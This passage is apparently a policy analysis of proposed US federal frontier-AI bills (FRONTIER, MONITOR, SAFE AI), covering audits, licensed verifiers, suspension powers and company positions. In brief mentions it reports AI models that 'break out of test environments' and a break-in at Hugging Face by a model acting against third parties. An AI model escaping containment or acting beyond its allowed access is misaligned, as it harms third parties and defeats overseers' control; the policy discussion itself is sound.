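The FRONTIER Act of July details how a federal system might work, with requirements that depend on a developer's size. Any company that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to publish a report when it deploys one. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

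An auditor could find that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was bad. The bill therefore adds another check for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Each would hire a government-licensed independent verification organization to judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough. Toner had asked the Senate for licensed auditors in 2024. Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had proposed in 2019 that governments license private regulators for AI, though Clark did not press the idea in his testimony.

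The July text sets an odd standard for precautions: they are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Altman told the Senate in 2025 that he expected AI's benefits to exceed its harms by orders of magnitude. Under that standard, anyone who accepted his estimate could approve a model with a substantial chance of killing thousands of people. Amodei's 2023 comparison of AI with aircraft implies a stricter rule, since regulators don't excuse an unsafe airliner because flying is useful.

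If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. According to Trahan's summary, this would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. This limit would prevent another improvised withdrawal like Anthropic's in June, at least if officials cited catastrophic risk.

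Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act with MONITOR and with the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Beyer, Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) | Nearest company position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of models | Government can block it | Needs government approval | Government can block it | Altman's licenses, 2023 |
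| Who checks models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Amodei's mix of outside experts and officials, 2023 |
| Limits on the pace of development | Yes | No | No | Amodei and Altman, Sept. 2026 |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | OpenAI and Microsoft wanted the opposite, 2025 |

MONITOR is closest to what Altman requested in 2023. SAFE AI resembles Amodei's testimony from that year because it would require models to meet government safety standards. FRONTIER has no binding federal standards, so it is closer to the transparency rules that Anthropic supported in 2025. All three bills are stricter than anything OpenAI asked the Senate for in 2025.

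SAFE AI also goes beyond the 2023 requests. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that seems to fit the break-in at Hugging Face. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Altman and Brockman published their own call for limits on November 30, days before the draft appeared, so the sponsors more likely drew on the employees' July statement or Amodei's September essay.

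When the sponsors released an outline of their AI safety legislation on November 19, Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself," and mentioned models that "break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Beyer also pointed to the incidents and to warnings from experts.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill. Politico published a leaked draft in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. That comparison sets a high standard, because officials had been holding models back that year without a specific law. Still, Amodei had called for "serious and binding" regulation in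 June, and by this account his company's draft was weaker than what two House members had already proposed.

Democrats will control the committees from January 2027, but they can't pass a bill without Republican votes, and Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, although a federal standard is possible. SAFE AI would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, that would be the middle of 2028.
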